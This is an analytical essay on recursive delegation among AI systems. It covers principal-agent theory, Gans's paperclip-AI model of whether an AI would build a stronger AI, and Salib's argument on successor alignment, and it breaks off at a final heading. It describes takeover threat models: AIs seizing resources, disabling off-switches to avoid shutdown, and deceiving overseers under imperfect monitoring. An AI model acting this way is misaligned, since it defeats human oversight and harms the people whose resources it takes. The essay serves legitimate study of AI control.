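# Recursive delegation among AI systems: the control problem when agents create agents

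## The control problem when the agent can delegate

Recursive delegation happens when someone who has received a task hands part or all of it to someone else, who may then do the same. With AI systems, it usually starts when a person gives a job to one system. That system creates or calls on a second, and the second may call on a third. In much current software, a supervising language model already splits a job into pieces, sends each to another model and assembles the answers. AI safety researchers came to the same structure from the worry that an AI able to build other AIs might build one more capable than itself. It would then face the same control problem as its own makers: how to ensure that an agent more capable than its principal does not act against the principal's interests. The economist Joshua Gans has defined this problem formally.

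In that vocabulary, the principal is the party that hands over a task and whose interests the work should serve, and the agent is the party that does the task. Either may be a human or an AI. Most of the difficulty arises because the agent may have goals of its own or know things the principal does not.

### Hidden information and hidden action

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the vocabulary of principal-agent problems to groups of language models. A principal may lack two kinds of information about an agent. Hidden information, which textbooks call adverse selection, concerns what the agent is, as when the seller of a used car knows whether it is a wreck before the buyer signs. Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what the agent does after the deal, as when an employee slacks off because nobody is watching.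 Either can cause agency loss, the gap between what the principal wanted and what the agent produced.

The worked example is set in a gold mine. An employer hires a miner and can see what the miner finds but not how hard the miner digs. A good find is worth 2,000 and a poor one 500. Hard work brings a good find two times in three, and shirking one time in three. Hard work is as bad for the miner as losing 10, while shirking has no such drawback. Suppose the wage is fixed. The miner, who decides last, receives the same wage either way and so shirks. The employer can foresee this and has no reason to pay more than zero, since the example rules out quitting. The employer therefore expects 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = 1,000.

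Backward induction means solving a sequence of choices from the last to the first. Here it gives an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice. The miner would lose 10 by working hard, and the employer would lose money by raising a fixed wage.

If the employer instead pays nothing for a poor find and a bonus of 100 for a good one, hard work brings the miner 2/3 × 100 − 10, or about 57, and shirking brings about 33. In equilibrium the miner now works hard, and the employer expects 2/3 × (2,000 − 100) + 1/3 × 500, or about 1,433. (Rauba and colleagues treat 100 as the lowest bonus that works, but with the effort cost they state, 30 would be enough.) An employer who could watch the digging could pay 10 for hard work and expect to keep 1,490. Compared with that, the agency loss is 490 under the fixed wage and about 57 under the bonus.

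The miner shirks because digging is unpleasant, and it isn't obvious that a language model has anything comparable. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, grant that most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but point out that designers may still give a system an incomplete objective, or the system may exploit loopholes in its objective. So agency loss does not require an agent with interests of its own. Rauba and colleagues go further, citing experiments in which models deceived their overseers and arguing that such scheming is a rational response to imperfect monitoring once an agent has a divergent goal, private information and some awareness of being watched.

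The remedy is harder to transfer to language models than the diagnosis. A bonus works on a miner who wants money. Rauba and colleagues argue that language models suit this kind of analysis better than people do, because developers explicitly train them to optimise objectives. That seems too quick, because a model trained towards one objective may not respond to a reward offered later. They concede that nobody has a clear account of what a contract between two language models would be.

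The information gap also remains when the principal is an AI. A human supervisor has limited time, and delegating has little point once reading an agent's intermediate steps takes longer than doing the job. For a language model, the limit is its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. If a supervisor and ten sub-agents all have windows of the same size, the supervisor cannot hold everything the sub-agents have read and written.

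### One more link

Suppose a human instructs one AI system, AI1, which then creates a second, AI2. AI1 is still the human's agent, but it is also AI2's principal and has the difficulties of a principal. It cannot observe everything AI2 does, and it may not know what kind of agent it has created.

Rauba and colleagues consider only one link, but their gold-mine figures can be extended to show what an extra link can cost. If a foreman stands between the employer and the miner, the employer promises the foreman a bonus for a good find, and the foreman decides how much of it to offer the miner, who needs 30 to work hard. A foreman who offers 30 keeps the rest of the bonus two times in three. A foreman who offers nothing keeps the whole bonus one time in three. Offering the 30 therefore pays only if the bonus is at least 60. A bonus of 50, more than enough for a miner hired directly, now buys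 no effort. A second foreman raises the threshold to 120 and a third to 240. With five, the employer would have to promise 960, which is more than hard work is worth to the employer. The exact doubling depends on these odds, but whenever a good result can come about by luck, an intermediary has some reason to keep an incentive instead of passing it on. Economists have studied richer versions, in which the two lower parties may also collude.

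AI2's position is also odd because it has two principals. American law has a settled category for this, the subagent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines a subagent as someone whom an agent appoints to do what the agent had agreed to do for its principal. The subagent is an agent of both. The appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct, and may appoint one only with actual or apparent authority. These rules cover persons, so they apply to software only by analogy, but the analogy helps separate two questions that are easily confused: whether AI1 was allowed to create AI2, and whom AI2 should obey afterwards.

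In the purely theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) similarly distinguishes the immediate delegator of a subtask from the ultimate principal. He also separates the power to withdraw an agent's authority from the power to switch the agent off. A customer may hold one and a vendor the other.

AI2's two principals, the user and AI1, can disagree without any malice on AI1's part. Suppose a user asks AI1 to speed up a website without touching the customer records, and AI1 tells AI2 to do whatever brings the loading time down. The user has set a limit that AI2 never received, and AI1's instruction permits AI2 to break it. AI1 may also have several principals before it creates anything. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, lists Anthropic, the operators who build products on the model and the end users, each with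 its own claim on the model's trust.

### Sub-agents, successors and self-modification

AI1 can extend its own abilities in different ways, and the question of whether its goals carry over looks different in each.

A sub-agent works for AI1 while AI1 keeps running, so AI1 can read the sub-agent's output and perhaps stop it. But the sub-agent's behaviour depends on both the instructions AI1 wrote and the training its developers gave it, and AI1 usually controls only the instructions. The training may have led to goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but departs from it in other situations. Running both agents on the same underlying model makes their dispositions more alike, but it doesn't supply a limit that AI1 forgot to include in the instructions.

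A successor replaces its creator and is usually more capable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, treats this as a special principal-agent problem. Unlike an employer, the initial agent decides exactly what the successor looks like, but the successor is much more intelligent than its creator. The survey finds two difficulties, which can arise without any malice. First, an agent that can't state its own goals in full detail can hardly guarantee that another agent will serve them. Second, the point of having a successor is that it will learn things and meet situations its creator could not have understood, so no list of instructions will cover them. The successor, in turn, must try to respect goals that it can see are inconsistent.

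Self-modification, in which an agent rewrites itself, seems safe because an agent that judges the future by its present goals should refuse any change that would make it pursue different ones. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Filan and colleagues showed in 2016 that this argument holds under three assumptions. The agent must evaluate future scenarios by its current utility function (the measure of how good it takes an outcome to be); it must be able to predict how a modification will affect its later behaviour; and the utility function must not itself favour modification. The second assumption is probably the most likely to fail, because an agent that tries to improve itself can damage its goals by accident, and to rule that out it would have to predict the behaviour of a more intelligent system.

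Delegation also faces a logical obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) considers an agent that acts only on what it can prove. Before modifying itself, the agent would have to prove that every judgement its later self might make is sound, but Löb's theorem, a well-known result in logic, stands in the way of proving even its present reasoning sound. One way around this is to let the modified agent prove theorems as an assistant but not act, which is safe but gives up most of the benefit of delegation.

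*Embedded Agency* argues that building a successor that shares one's goals is not deeply different from keeping one's own goals the same over time, because an agent's future self is just another part of the world it has to deal with. In practice, the two still differ in how much the creator can adjust. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It calls anything that can set goals an entity, including AIs whose behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. An entity can configure its own subsystems as it pleases, but it cannot simply change the goals of another entity that works inside its system. In the paper's running example, a delivery company can fit a truck with different brakes but can only influence the driver from outside, through constraints and incentives.

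An ordinary program that starts a sub-process is configuring a subsystem. AI1 can configure AI2 to a degree by choosing its instructions and tools, but the more AI2 plans for itself, the more AI1's position resembles the company's. Tightly restricting AI2 also has a drawback. Chin and colleagues describe a trade-off between alignment and what they call variety, the range of disturbances a system can cope with, because rules that keep a subordinate aligned also limit how it can respond to surprises.

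### Three conditions for stable delegation

Delegation is stable when every generation of agents, acting on its own goals, keeps the first principal's limits and passes them on. This definition can be divided into three conditions. The division is a way to organize the literature and does not come from any single paper.

First, each generation needs an incentive to keep the limits. The gold mine example shows how a contract can supply that incentive and how an intermediary can absorb it. An incentive can also reward the wrong thing. In an example from Chin and colleagues, a delivery company pays a bonus for completed deliveries and counts a delivery as complete when the driver scans the barcode at the address, so the driver scans the parcel and keeps it. An AI that creates another AI and judges it by a measurable score can be tricked in the same way.

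The second condition is inheritance, meaning that agents must pass their limits on intact to the agents they create. An agent may obey a limit perfectly and still have no reason to build it into anything else. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of the quantilizer, a proposed design that avoids optimising too hard. It picks at random from the best few actions in a set that its designers trust on average, instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. If the average error in that set is at most *c*, then choosing from the top 1 per cent keeps the expected overestimate to at most 100*c*. But a quantilizer has no special reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too, so this guarantee may last only one generation. The same problem arises in work on corrigible agents, which have no incentive to resist correction or shutdown sent through the designated channels.

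Limits can also weaken simply because agents obey. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. When every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misreading near the top passes all the way down because no agent questions it.

The third condition is that a creator can check what it has created. Almost by definition, it can't completely check a more capable agent, since it would hardly need an agent whose every move it could predict. It needs grounds for trusting that the agent is applying its intelligence to the right goals, without knowing what the agent will do. Checking is harder in a long chain. If agent A delegates to B and B delegates to C, A may have no agreement with C and no view of its work, and B may prefer not to reveal who C is. Tomašev and colleagues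 suggest that B should monitor C and send A a signed report, while A monitors how well B monitors, perhaps with a trusted third party to certify B's methods. This is practical, but the human at the top has to rely on reports about reports, and one careless checker partway down leaves everything below it unchecked.

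## Gans's model of an AI that declines to build a stronger one

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Joshua Gans uses an economic model to examine whether an AI that understood the control problem would build a stronger AI. He finds assumptions under which it would not. The same text appeared as a working paper (Gans, 2018) of the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American organisation that circulates such papers for comment without peer review. The legal scholar Peter Salib, in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), calls Gans's paper the only earlier academic paper to examine formally whether an AI that could improve itself would have an incentive to do so.

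Gans starts from a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone builds an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI is intelligent enough, it finds ways to turn almost anything into paperclips and takes the materials from everyone else. It also stops people from switching it off, because it could not make paperclips while off. Gans calls the outcome in which the AI takes everything a paperclip apocalypse.

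Economists have long studied how to make agents serve their principals, but Gans doubts that their tools are enough here. A bonus like the gold miner's reduces agency loss without removing it, and with a powerful AI the possible loss is total. He thinks the only sure way to prevent a powerful agent from doing harm is to give it no agency. He also expects that some engineer will eventually switch on a paperclip AI, regardless of what everyone else thinks, so he examines what the AI would choose to do next.

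### The jungle economy

In standard economic models, people exchange goods voluntarily. An AI that could take what it wanted would not need to trade, so Gans borrows a model in which strength decides who gets what. In *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2007) rank agents by strength and let a stronger agent take anything a weaker one holds. Strength need not be physical, and their examples include the power to persuade people to act against their own interests and the seniority that secures a good space in an office car park.

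In a jungle equilibrium, no agent wants anything that it could take from a weaker one. Suppose three people each want one of three houses. The strongest takes the house she likes best, the next strongest chooses between the other two, and the weakest gets the last one. Nobody can then get a house they like better by force.

Gans's jungle contains a continuum of humans, whose strength *s* runs from 0 to 1. A human of strength *s* holds f(s) units of a single resource. There is also one AI, which starts with nothing. If the AI is stronger than the strongest human and would still gain from more of the resource when it had nearly all of it, then it takes everything in the only equilibrium (Proposition 1).

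The proof is trivial, as Gans says. Piccione and Rubinstein deliberately avoided this case by limiting how much each agent can consume, because otherwise the strongest agent gets everything and little can be learned from the model. The case matters to Gans because the paperclip story is about an agent with no such limit. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove that the equilibrium they construct is efficient, meaning that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. But efficiency doesn't protect the humans. An outcome in which the AI has everything is also efficient, since giving anything back would leave it with fewer paperclips.

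Gans also keeps their rule that agents cannot form coalitions, so the AI only needs to be stronger than each individual human. Real people can pool their strength in armies and governments, which makes the apocalypse easier to bring about in the model than in reality.

How much of the world's resources a paperclip AI can use depends on its technology. Paperclips now need certain metals, so the AI would have no use for most resources, but it could research ways to use other materials. If it spends θ units on research and can then use r(θ) units, it has r(θ) − θ left for paperclips, and it should keep spending until one more unit of research makes just one more unit usable. For example, if r(θ) = 4√θ and the world has 10 units, the AI spends 4, makes 8 usable and has 4 left for paperclips. A fifth unit of research would make only about 0.94 more units usable, so the AI stops there and leaves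 the other 2 units unused. With high enough returns to research, it would continue until it could use everything.

### How much power is worth buying

Proposition 1 assumes that the AI is strong, and Gans next asks where that strength would come from. A newly built paperclip AI can learn to make paperclips, but it has no special means of taking resources or protecting its own, so its strength is arguably 0. Reaching strength *s* takes c(s) in resources, and each further step takes at least as much as the one before. The AI values strength only for the resources it brings.

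An AI that buys strength *y* can take everything that humans weaker than *y* hold. It therefore chooses *y* to maximise

∫₀ʸ f(s) ds − c(y),

which is what it takes minus what the necessary strength costs.

Suppose f(s) = 10 for everyone, so that humanity holds 10 units in all, and c(s) = 4s². The AI's net gain is 10y − 4y². This rises until y = 1, because even the last step in strength brings in resources at a rate of 10 and uses them at a rate of 8. The AI takes all 10 units, uses 4 to build its strength and has 6 left for paperclips.

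If power costs more, with c(s) = 10s², the net gain becomes 10y − 10y², which peaks at y = 0.5. The AI takes 5 units from the weaker half of humanity, spends 2.5 on power and has 2.5 left. It does not rob the stronger half, because that would cost more than it brought in.

Proposition 2 gives two conditions, either of which is enough for the AI to take everything. The first is that f(s) exceeds the marginal cost of strength, c′(s), at every level, so every increase in strength is worth making. The second is that f(s) never rises faster than c′(s) and still exceeds it at s = 1. The second condition is redundant because it implies the first. If the gap between f(s) and c′(s) never widens as s rises and is still positive at s = 1, it must be positive at every lower level too.

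The AI must also have enough resources for the early steps. Suppose the weak own almost nothing and the strong own a great deal, with f(s) = 20s and c(s) = 4s. Humanity again holds 10 units, and taking all of them would again leave the AI with 6 after costs. But up to a strength of 0.4, the AI would have spent more than it had taken, so an AI that starts with nothing and cannot borrow would never begin. Gans therefore requires that what the AI has taken so far always covers the cost of the next step, and that it can take from the weakest human at no cost. Gans notes that philosophers usually suppose the AI starts by persuading people or trading services with them.

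### When a creator faces a control problem

Gans can now define the control problem exactly. Take a creator of strength *s* who is able to switch on an AI of strength sₐ. The creator has a control problem if there is

- a conflict of interest: the AI's utility function differs from the creator's (πₐ ≠ πₛ);
- a large appetite: the amount of the resource that would suit the AI best is greater than ∫₀ˢ f(s) ds, which is everything held by agents no stronger than the creator;
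- superior power: sₐ > s.

If all these conditions hold, a creator who switches the AI on loses everything. The appetite condition is the least obvious. With f(s) = 10, the people weaker than a creator of strength 0.3 hold 3 units in total. An AI that wanted only 2 units could get them from those people and leave the creator alone, but one that wanted 5 could not.

An off-switch offers little protection, since an AI that meets these conditions has both a reason and the power to disable it. Gans mentions the off-switch game, a model in which an AI lets a human keep the switch, but argues that the AI in that model shares the human's interests, so there is no conflict between them.

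Nothing in the definition requires the creator to be human, and the rest of Gans's argument depends on that.

### Why the paperclip AI leaves the stronger AI off

So far the paperclip AI has acquired strength for itself, much as a person might buy a tool. Gans now adds two assumptions about how an AI improves. The first, A1, is that an AI can improve itself only by employing one or more other AIs with targeted goals. His reason is that mental work goes better when workers specialise in different parts of it, an idea he traces to Charles Babbage in 1832. An AI that wants to make paperclips out of wood could build a specialist whose goal is to turn wood into suitable metal. If it wants the metal in existing buildings, it could build one that attacks the buildings and pulls them down. Gans classes the first specialist's work as research and the second's as power accumulation.

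Assumption A2 is that increasing power requires power-accumulation capabilities. Together with A1, this means that a paperclip AI cannot make itself stronger, and a research specialist cannot do so on its behalf. The paperclip AI would have to build a power-accumulating AI and switch it on.

In Proposition 3, Gans states that no AI will switch on a power-accumulating AI unless it is one itself. He proves this by backward induction. Once it is running, a power-accumulating AI wants as much power as possible, so it spends every resource it can get on gaining more. The paperclip AI has a strength of 0, so any power at all makes the new AI stronger than its creator and able to take whatever its creator holds. Gans assumes that the paperclip AI is superintelligent and understands all the implications of improving itself, so it foresees this. It leaves the new AI off because it would make no paperclips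 after switching it on, and can make some otherwise.

Gans adds that forcing the new AI to hand over whatever it did not spend on power would not help. An AI that cared only about power would have nothing left to hand over. In the earlier example with c(s) = 4s², an AI that cared about paperclips would stop at a strength of 1 and have 6 units left, but one that cared only about power would spend those 6 as well and end with a strength of about 1.6. With c(s) = 10s², the AI that cared only about power would go past the sensible stopping point of 0.5 and approach a strength of 1, where the cost of its strength equals the 10 units it has taken.

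The other side of Gans's comparison is weaker. It requires the paperclip AI to make at least some paperclips if it leaves the new AI off, but the paperclip AI starts with no strength or resources. It would have to get materials from its maker, from unclaimed resources or through trade, and in the jungle, any human who wanted those materials could take them. The comparison therefore makes sense only if something outside the model, such as property law, protects what the AI has.

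A creator with some strength might be at less risk from its subordinate. If gaining power takes many resources, a subordinate that wants resources stops building strength at 0.5 and cannot overpower a creator of strength 0.7. To extend the result to creators of any strength, Gans again assumes the conditions of Proposition 2, under which becoming stronger than everyone else is worth the resources it takes.

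A research AI may well have a conflict of interest with the paperclip AI, since research uses resources that could have become paperclips. But unlike a power-accumulating AI, it gains no power from its work, so the paperclip AI can withhold resources from it. Proposition 3 rules out the remaining danger, that the research AI will build a power-accumulating AI of its own, because the research AI can foresee that such an AI would take its resources. The paperclip AI can therefore switch the research AI on without telling it what not to build.

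The safety of research depends heavily on A2. Turning wood into metal is clearly different from pulling down buildings, but a chemistry AI looking for new sources of metal might also discover an explosive. If it could pass on the recipe, the paperclip AI would become stronger without having switched on a power-accumulating AI. Gans says, when discussing power-accumulating AIs, that one might transfer the technological means of power to its creator. A2 rules out a research AI doing the same. Research also gives the paperclip AI more reason to take resources, because it makes more of the world useful for paperclips. After enough research, the AI would gain from taking everything, and only its lack of strength would stop it.

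### What the result would mean for people

If the assumptions hold, a paperclip AI will employ research AIs and get better at making paperclips, but it will remain unable to take resources by force. Gans concludes that it would have to obtain them through voluntary trade and that humans "cannot be made worse off" by its existence. He also suggests that rules about what AIs may own could be self-enforcing, since an AI might gain more from the protection of property rights than from getting around them.

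The claim that nobody would be worse off goes too far. People who trade voluntarily expect to gain, but their trades can hurt third parties. An AI that bought up most of the world's steel would raise the price for builders and carmakers.

The line between trading and taking is also unclear in Gans's own account. He lists innovative ways of trading among the methods an AI might use to appropriate resources. In a column for general readers, *AI and the paperclip problem* (2018), he says that power might take the form of violence or some ability to persuade. An AI with a strength of 0 would therefore have to be superintelligent yet unable to persuade anyone to hand over their savings, which is hard to believe.

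The result also does not cover an AI that someone builds to gain power. Proposition 3 applies to AIs that have some other goal, and a human who does not fear the consequences can still switch on a power-accumulating AI directly. In the column, Gans calls this the greater risk.

This is a peculiar example of stable delegation because the human's limit, that the AI not seize resources, holds even though the AI doesn't share it and never passes it on. The limit holds because the AI refuses to delegate at the one point where delegation would be dangerous, and it refuses because it can't control what it would create. If researchers found a reliable way to control a more powerful AI, and the paperclip AI could use it too, the AI would lose its reason for restraint.

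### The conflict of interest in the proof

In the proof of Proposition 3, the new AI wants power for its own sake. Gans assumes the conflict of interest between the two AIs through his choice of the new AI's utility function, rather than deriving it. Because the new AI is also stronger than its creator and indifferent to paperclips, the creator loses everything. The paperclip AI would prefer a subordinate that was good at gaining power but wanted to hand over what it gained.

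Gans considers contractible rewards, where the principal can specify exactly what it wants and reward only that. Humans face a control problem partly because they cannot write their own utility function into an AI. A paperclip AI could perhaps do better by giving its subordinate the goal of supplying it with resources for paperclips.

Gans replies that the subordinate may not switch itself off when its work is done. Once it has gained enough power, taken the resources and handed them over, it has no reason to exist and ought to switch off. But it can't undo being off, and it can't be certain that its creator will never need it again. Gans argues that if it sees any chance that the creator still needs it, it will stay on. If it sees any chance that it will need more power, it will keep accumulating power, using resources that the paperclip AI would rather turn into paperclips. The paperclip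 AI then has a conflict of interest with a subordinate stronger than itself.

The reasoning resembles a point of Bostrom's that Gans cites. An AI told to make exactly one million paperclips can never be completely sure that it has counted correctly, so it may use more and more resources to recount them. Gans allows that complete trust could solve this problem, because the AI could ask someone else whether the job was finished. In Gans's model, the obvious one for the subordinate to ask is the paperclip AI that created it, since the subordinate's job is to meet that AI's need for resources. His reply therefore also requires the subordinate to distrust its creator's answer.

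Even if it does, the reply supports a weaker conclusion than Proposition 3. It shows that the subordinate would keep something back, but the proof assumes it would keep everything. Suppose the paperclip AI could get 1 unit by trade if it left the subordinate off. In the example with cheap power, a subordinate that took everything from humanity would have 6 units to hand over. If it kept 2, the paperclip AI would still get 4 and be better off for having switched it on. The paperclip AI would be worse off only if the subordinate kept more than 5 of the 6.

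A subordinate might keep that much if even a tiny chance of needing more power mattered more to it than all the paperclips that keeping the resources prevented. But if it wanted its creator to have resources, it would count what it kept as a loss, and at some point that loss would exceed the benefit of being prepared. The paperclip AI would then face ordinary agency loss, like the employer's in the gold mine, and principals often delegate despite that.

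Gans sets a much higher standard in *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, the Digitopoly blog post that introduced the paper. There, the paperclip AI builds a "Terminator" AI and keeps its off-switch, and the Terminator comes to see both the switch and its creator as threats. Gans says the paperclip AI will not take the risk unless it is 100 per cent certain of keeping control. His three propositions do not support this because they contain no probabilities. They also leave out an AI that copies its own goal into its creation, or one that takes the risk of building an AI it does not fully trust.

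### An AI that improves without a second agent

Gans also worries that the argument fails for an integrated AI, one that improves itself without creating a separate agent. The paperclip AI then has no other agent to fear, so Proposition 2 applies again. The AI acquires as much strength as is worthwhile, which may be enough to take everything.

Gans's case for A1 does not exclude such an AI. The advantages of specialisation suggest that an AI would improve faster with the help of specialists, but they do not show that it could not improve alone. Gans acknowledges that he simply assumes specialists are the only path. Suppose instead that the paperclip AI could raise its own strength at twice the cost a specialist would face, so that c(s) = 8s². It would choose a strength of 0.625, take 6.25 units from the weaker five-eighths of humanity and have about 3.1 left after subtracting the cost of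 its strength, compared with the 1 unit it could get by trade. With these figures, improving alone would beat trade unless it cost more than six times as much as using a specialist. An AI that mistrusted specialists would therefore have good reason to accept the slower route.

Gans's defence is that an AI that learns and improves may in effect become a different entity, even if no second agent exists. The old AI would then have to bind its future self to the original goal. In the blog post, he imagines a paperclip AI that worries about changing its goals without noticing. In the column, he describes self-improvement as an AI rewriting its code to become a new AI. This would extend his argument to self-modification, but only if an AI is likely to lose its goal when it changes itself. He says he cannot answer that question in his paper. He concedes that the danger returns if an AI can learn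 and still hold itself to its original goal. In the column, he makes the same concession for AIs that can "just do it" or can solve the control problem with perfect confidence.

Salib finds two strong assumptions in the model and calls both contestable. The first is that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower AIs specialised in accumulating power. The second is that it could not solve the alignment problem, meaning it could not make the new AI share its goals. Gans states only the first as a formal assumption. The second comes in through the utility function in the proof and the reply about contractible rewards.

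Gans's argument depends mostly on assumption A1, and especially on the words "with targeted goals". It matters less whether the new AI is a separate agent. A separate agent with exactly the same goal as the paperclip AI would pose no control problem, because their interests would not conflict. An AI that rewrote itself and lost its goal in the process would be as dangerous to that goal as any rival. The paperclip AI holds back because whatever ends up with the power may have a different goal. The benefits of specialisation are a reason to give a new AI different skills, but not different goals. Gans's only support for the claim that its goals would diverge anyway is the argument about a subordinate that cannot be sure its work is finished.

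## Whether an AI could align its successor, and whether it would take the risk

Gans's paperclip AI would have no reason to leave a stronger AI switched off if it could give that AI the same goal. This looks easy, because "make as many paperclips as possible" is short, and an AI that can read its own code could perhaps copy the relevant lines.

*Successor alignment*, by elifland and niplav on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, defines the successor alignment problem as the problem an AI has to solve to build more capable AIs that are aligned to itself. Salib argues that an AI would find this about as hard as people find aligning AI to themselves. He goes through the ways a first AI, AI1, might try to pass its goal to a stronger AI2, and finds a fault in each.

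### Copying the goal

Salib starts with the objective function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training. It is ordinary code, so AI1 can copy it. But if the function gives AI1 credit only for the paperclips AI1 makes, the copy will give AI2 credit only for its own. The two AIs will then compete for the same steel, and AI2 will win because it is more capable, so AI1's score will fall to zero even if total output rises.

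Salib says in a footnote that the conflict disappears if both functions give credit for every paperclip in the universe. He thinks training is unlikely to produce such goals. An AI rewarded whenever anyone made a paperclip would learn very little, since most of the reward would have nothing to do with its own behaviour. Developers therefore reward an AI for what it does itself, and Salib expects the goals it learns to refer to itself too. That last step is doubtful, because if AI1 is the only thing making paperclips in its training environment, it earns the same reward whether it wants paperclips to exist or wants to make them itself, so training alone doesn't settle which goal it learns.

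AI1 could rule out competition by sharing its objective function with AI2, so that both use a single piece of code, stored in one place and producing one score, rather than separate copies. The two AIs could run side by side, or AI1 could become AI2 by retraining itself on new data. Salib replies that AI1 may not care about the score.

Human evolution is an example of goal misgeneralisation. Natural selection favoured humans who left many descendants, but we came to want food, sex and other things that tended to go with having descendants. Learning about evolution has not changed what we want. Salib asks how many people would abandon the goal of not starving in exchange for descendants who were 20 per cent more fertile.

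In his example, training rewards AI1 for making paperclips, which it does by bending metal. AI1 comes to value bending metal into the shape of paperclips rather than paperclips themselves, which can also be plastic. It then trains AI2 with the same objective function to find better methods. AI2 finds that casting paperclips is more efficient than bending them, and because casting brings it large rewards, it comes to value casting. AI2 is an improvement according to the objective function, but it casts metal that AI1 could have bent. AI1 would therefore want to stop AI2, and AI2, expecting this, would have a reason to destroy AI1 first.

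Experiments have produced errors of this kind on a small scale. Salib describes an AI trained to open chests, each of which took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When researchers gave the AI twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Salib expects such errors by default because many different goals earn the same reward in training, so an AI is likely to hit on an unintended one first. Concrete goals are also easier to plan around. A person can decide what to do in the morning by thinking about food, but not by estimating how many descendants they will have. Developers also discard AIs that visibly cheat to raise their scores, which removes some of the AIs that care about the score itself.

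The online post *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* has an example with one more generation. Developers train an AI on mazes whose exit is always at position (10, 10), and it learns to head for (10, 10) instead of for the exit. The AI then writes a route-finding program, which tries to get as far as possible from (0, 0). If (10, 10) is the far corner of the maze, all three goals lead to the same place. In a bigger maze with its exit somewhere else, they lead to three different places. The post's author later called the post confused, partly because its advice, to avoid AIs that optimise, seemed to amount to never building powerful AI. The maze example still clearly illustrates how a goal could drift a little at each step.

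AI1 might try to give AI2 its own real goal, bending, instead of the objective function. But a learned goal is spread across billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody knows how to find it. AI1 would first have to learn to interpret its own network, a problem human researchers have not solved.

### Exact copies and faster hardware

AI1 doesn't need to understand its network to copy it. It could make millions of exact copies of itself, all with AI1's goals, and have them work in parallel. Salib objects that large groups such as companies and governments often do things that their members don't want. And if AI1's goal is self-referential, it would have created millions of competitors.

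Salib's example of such a goal is "maximize the metal that AI1 bends", and a copy that took this literally would help AI1 bend metal. The copies become rivals only if the goal amounts to "maximize the metal that I bend" and each copy takes "I" to mean itself. Even then, one copy is no stronger than AI1, so it doesn't meet Gans's condition of superior power.

AI1 could also leave its network alone and run it on faster hardware. Salib concedes that this kind of self-improvement would be relatively low-risk, though limited. He thinks AI1 might have to build a semiconductor factory, which would give people a chance to notice. That seems unnecessary, since an AI with money could rent faster chips. Salib also suspects that speed could change an AI's goals, as a simulated human brain running very fast would solve problems differently and struggle to deal with objects in a slow world.

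Salib concludes that aligning AI2 would be roughly as hard for AI1 as aligning AI1 is for people. His cases support only the weaker claim that AI1 has no method guaranteed to work. AI1 still has an advantage over its makers, because it can start from a copy that already has its goals and add capabilities gradually, checking for drift as it goes. Human researchers have no AI with human goals to start from. How much this helps AI1 depends on how quickly goals drift in retraining, which Salib does not estimate.

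### Which ability comes first

An AI will hold back for Salib's reasons only if it sees the danger and can't yet remove it. He therefore distinguishes three capabilities. Self-improvement is an AI's ability to create a more capable AI, by changing itself or building another. Risk apprehension is the ability to see that the more capable AI might have different goals. Alignment is the ability to give the more capable AI the creator's goals, which need not be good for humans.

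The three capabilities could emerge in six orders.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to humans, as Salib first rates it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement, risk apprehension, alignment | Improves until it sees the risk, then pauses until it has solved alignment | Moderate |
| Self-improvement, alignment, risk apprehension | Improves at once and never pauses | High |
| Risk apprehension, self-improvement, alignment | Holds back from the start until it has solved alignment | Low |
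| Risk apprehension, alignment, self-improvement | Holds back from the start until it can improve itself safely | Low |
| Alignment, risk apprehension, self-improvement | Improves without pause as soon as it can | High |
| Alignment, self-improvement, risk apprehension | Improves without pause as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AIs to gain the easier capabilities first. To see the risk, an AI must know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself on purpose, it must know this and also be an expert in machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Similarly, most people can follow the argument that AI might be dangerous, a few can advance the technology, and none has solved alignment. When Salib wrote in 2024, the language model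 GPT-4 could explain the risks, including the risk that one AI poses to another, but did not seem very good at machine learning research.

The most likely order is therefore risk apprehension, self-improvement, then alignment. Salib predicts from this that AI progress will level off once AIs are about as capable as people, "at least if the AIs have any say". An AI at that level would see the danger and put off improving itself until it had solved alignment. People would be working on the same problem with about the same ability, and might solve it first. They could also waste the opportunity by building superhuman AIs themselves.

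Salib argues that if the dangerous orders are likely, humans should be close to solving alignment, which would be good news. If AIs usually learned alignment before self-improvement, alignment would have to be the easier of the two, and people can already improve AI. But this inference assumes that alignment is equally hard for humans and AIs. An AI that can start from a copy of itself, or whose goal is much simpler than human values, might find alignment easy while people still found it hard, so the dangerous orders could be likely even if humans were not close to solving alignment.

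It is also uncertain whether an AI that can explain the risk will heed it. GPT-4 explained the argument when someone asked, but a model might not apply it during a task. *Alignment Problems All the Way Down* describes a stage of middling competence at which an AI can create another optimiser but can't align it, or doesn't realise that creating it is a bad idea. Many human developers see the danger and build AI anyway. Salib suggests an arms race may be the reason, though he thinks AIs could resist such pressure collectively.

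### Why an AI might gamble

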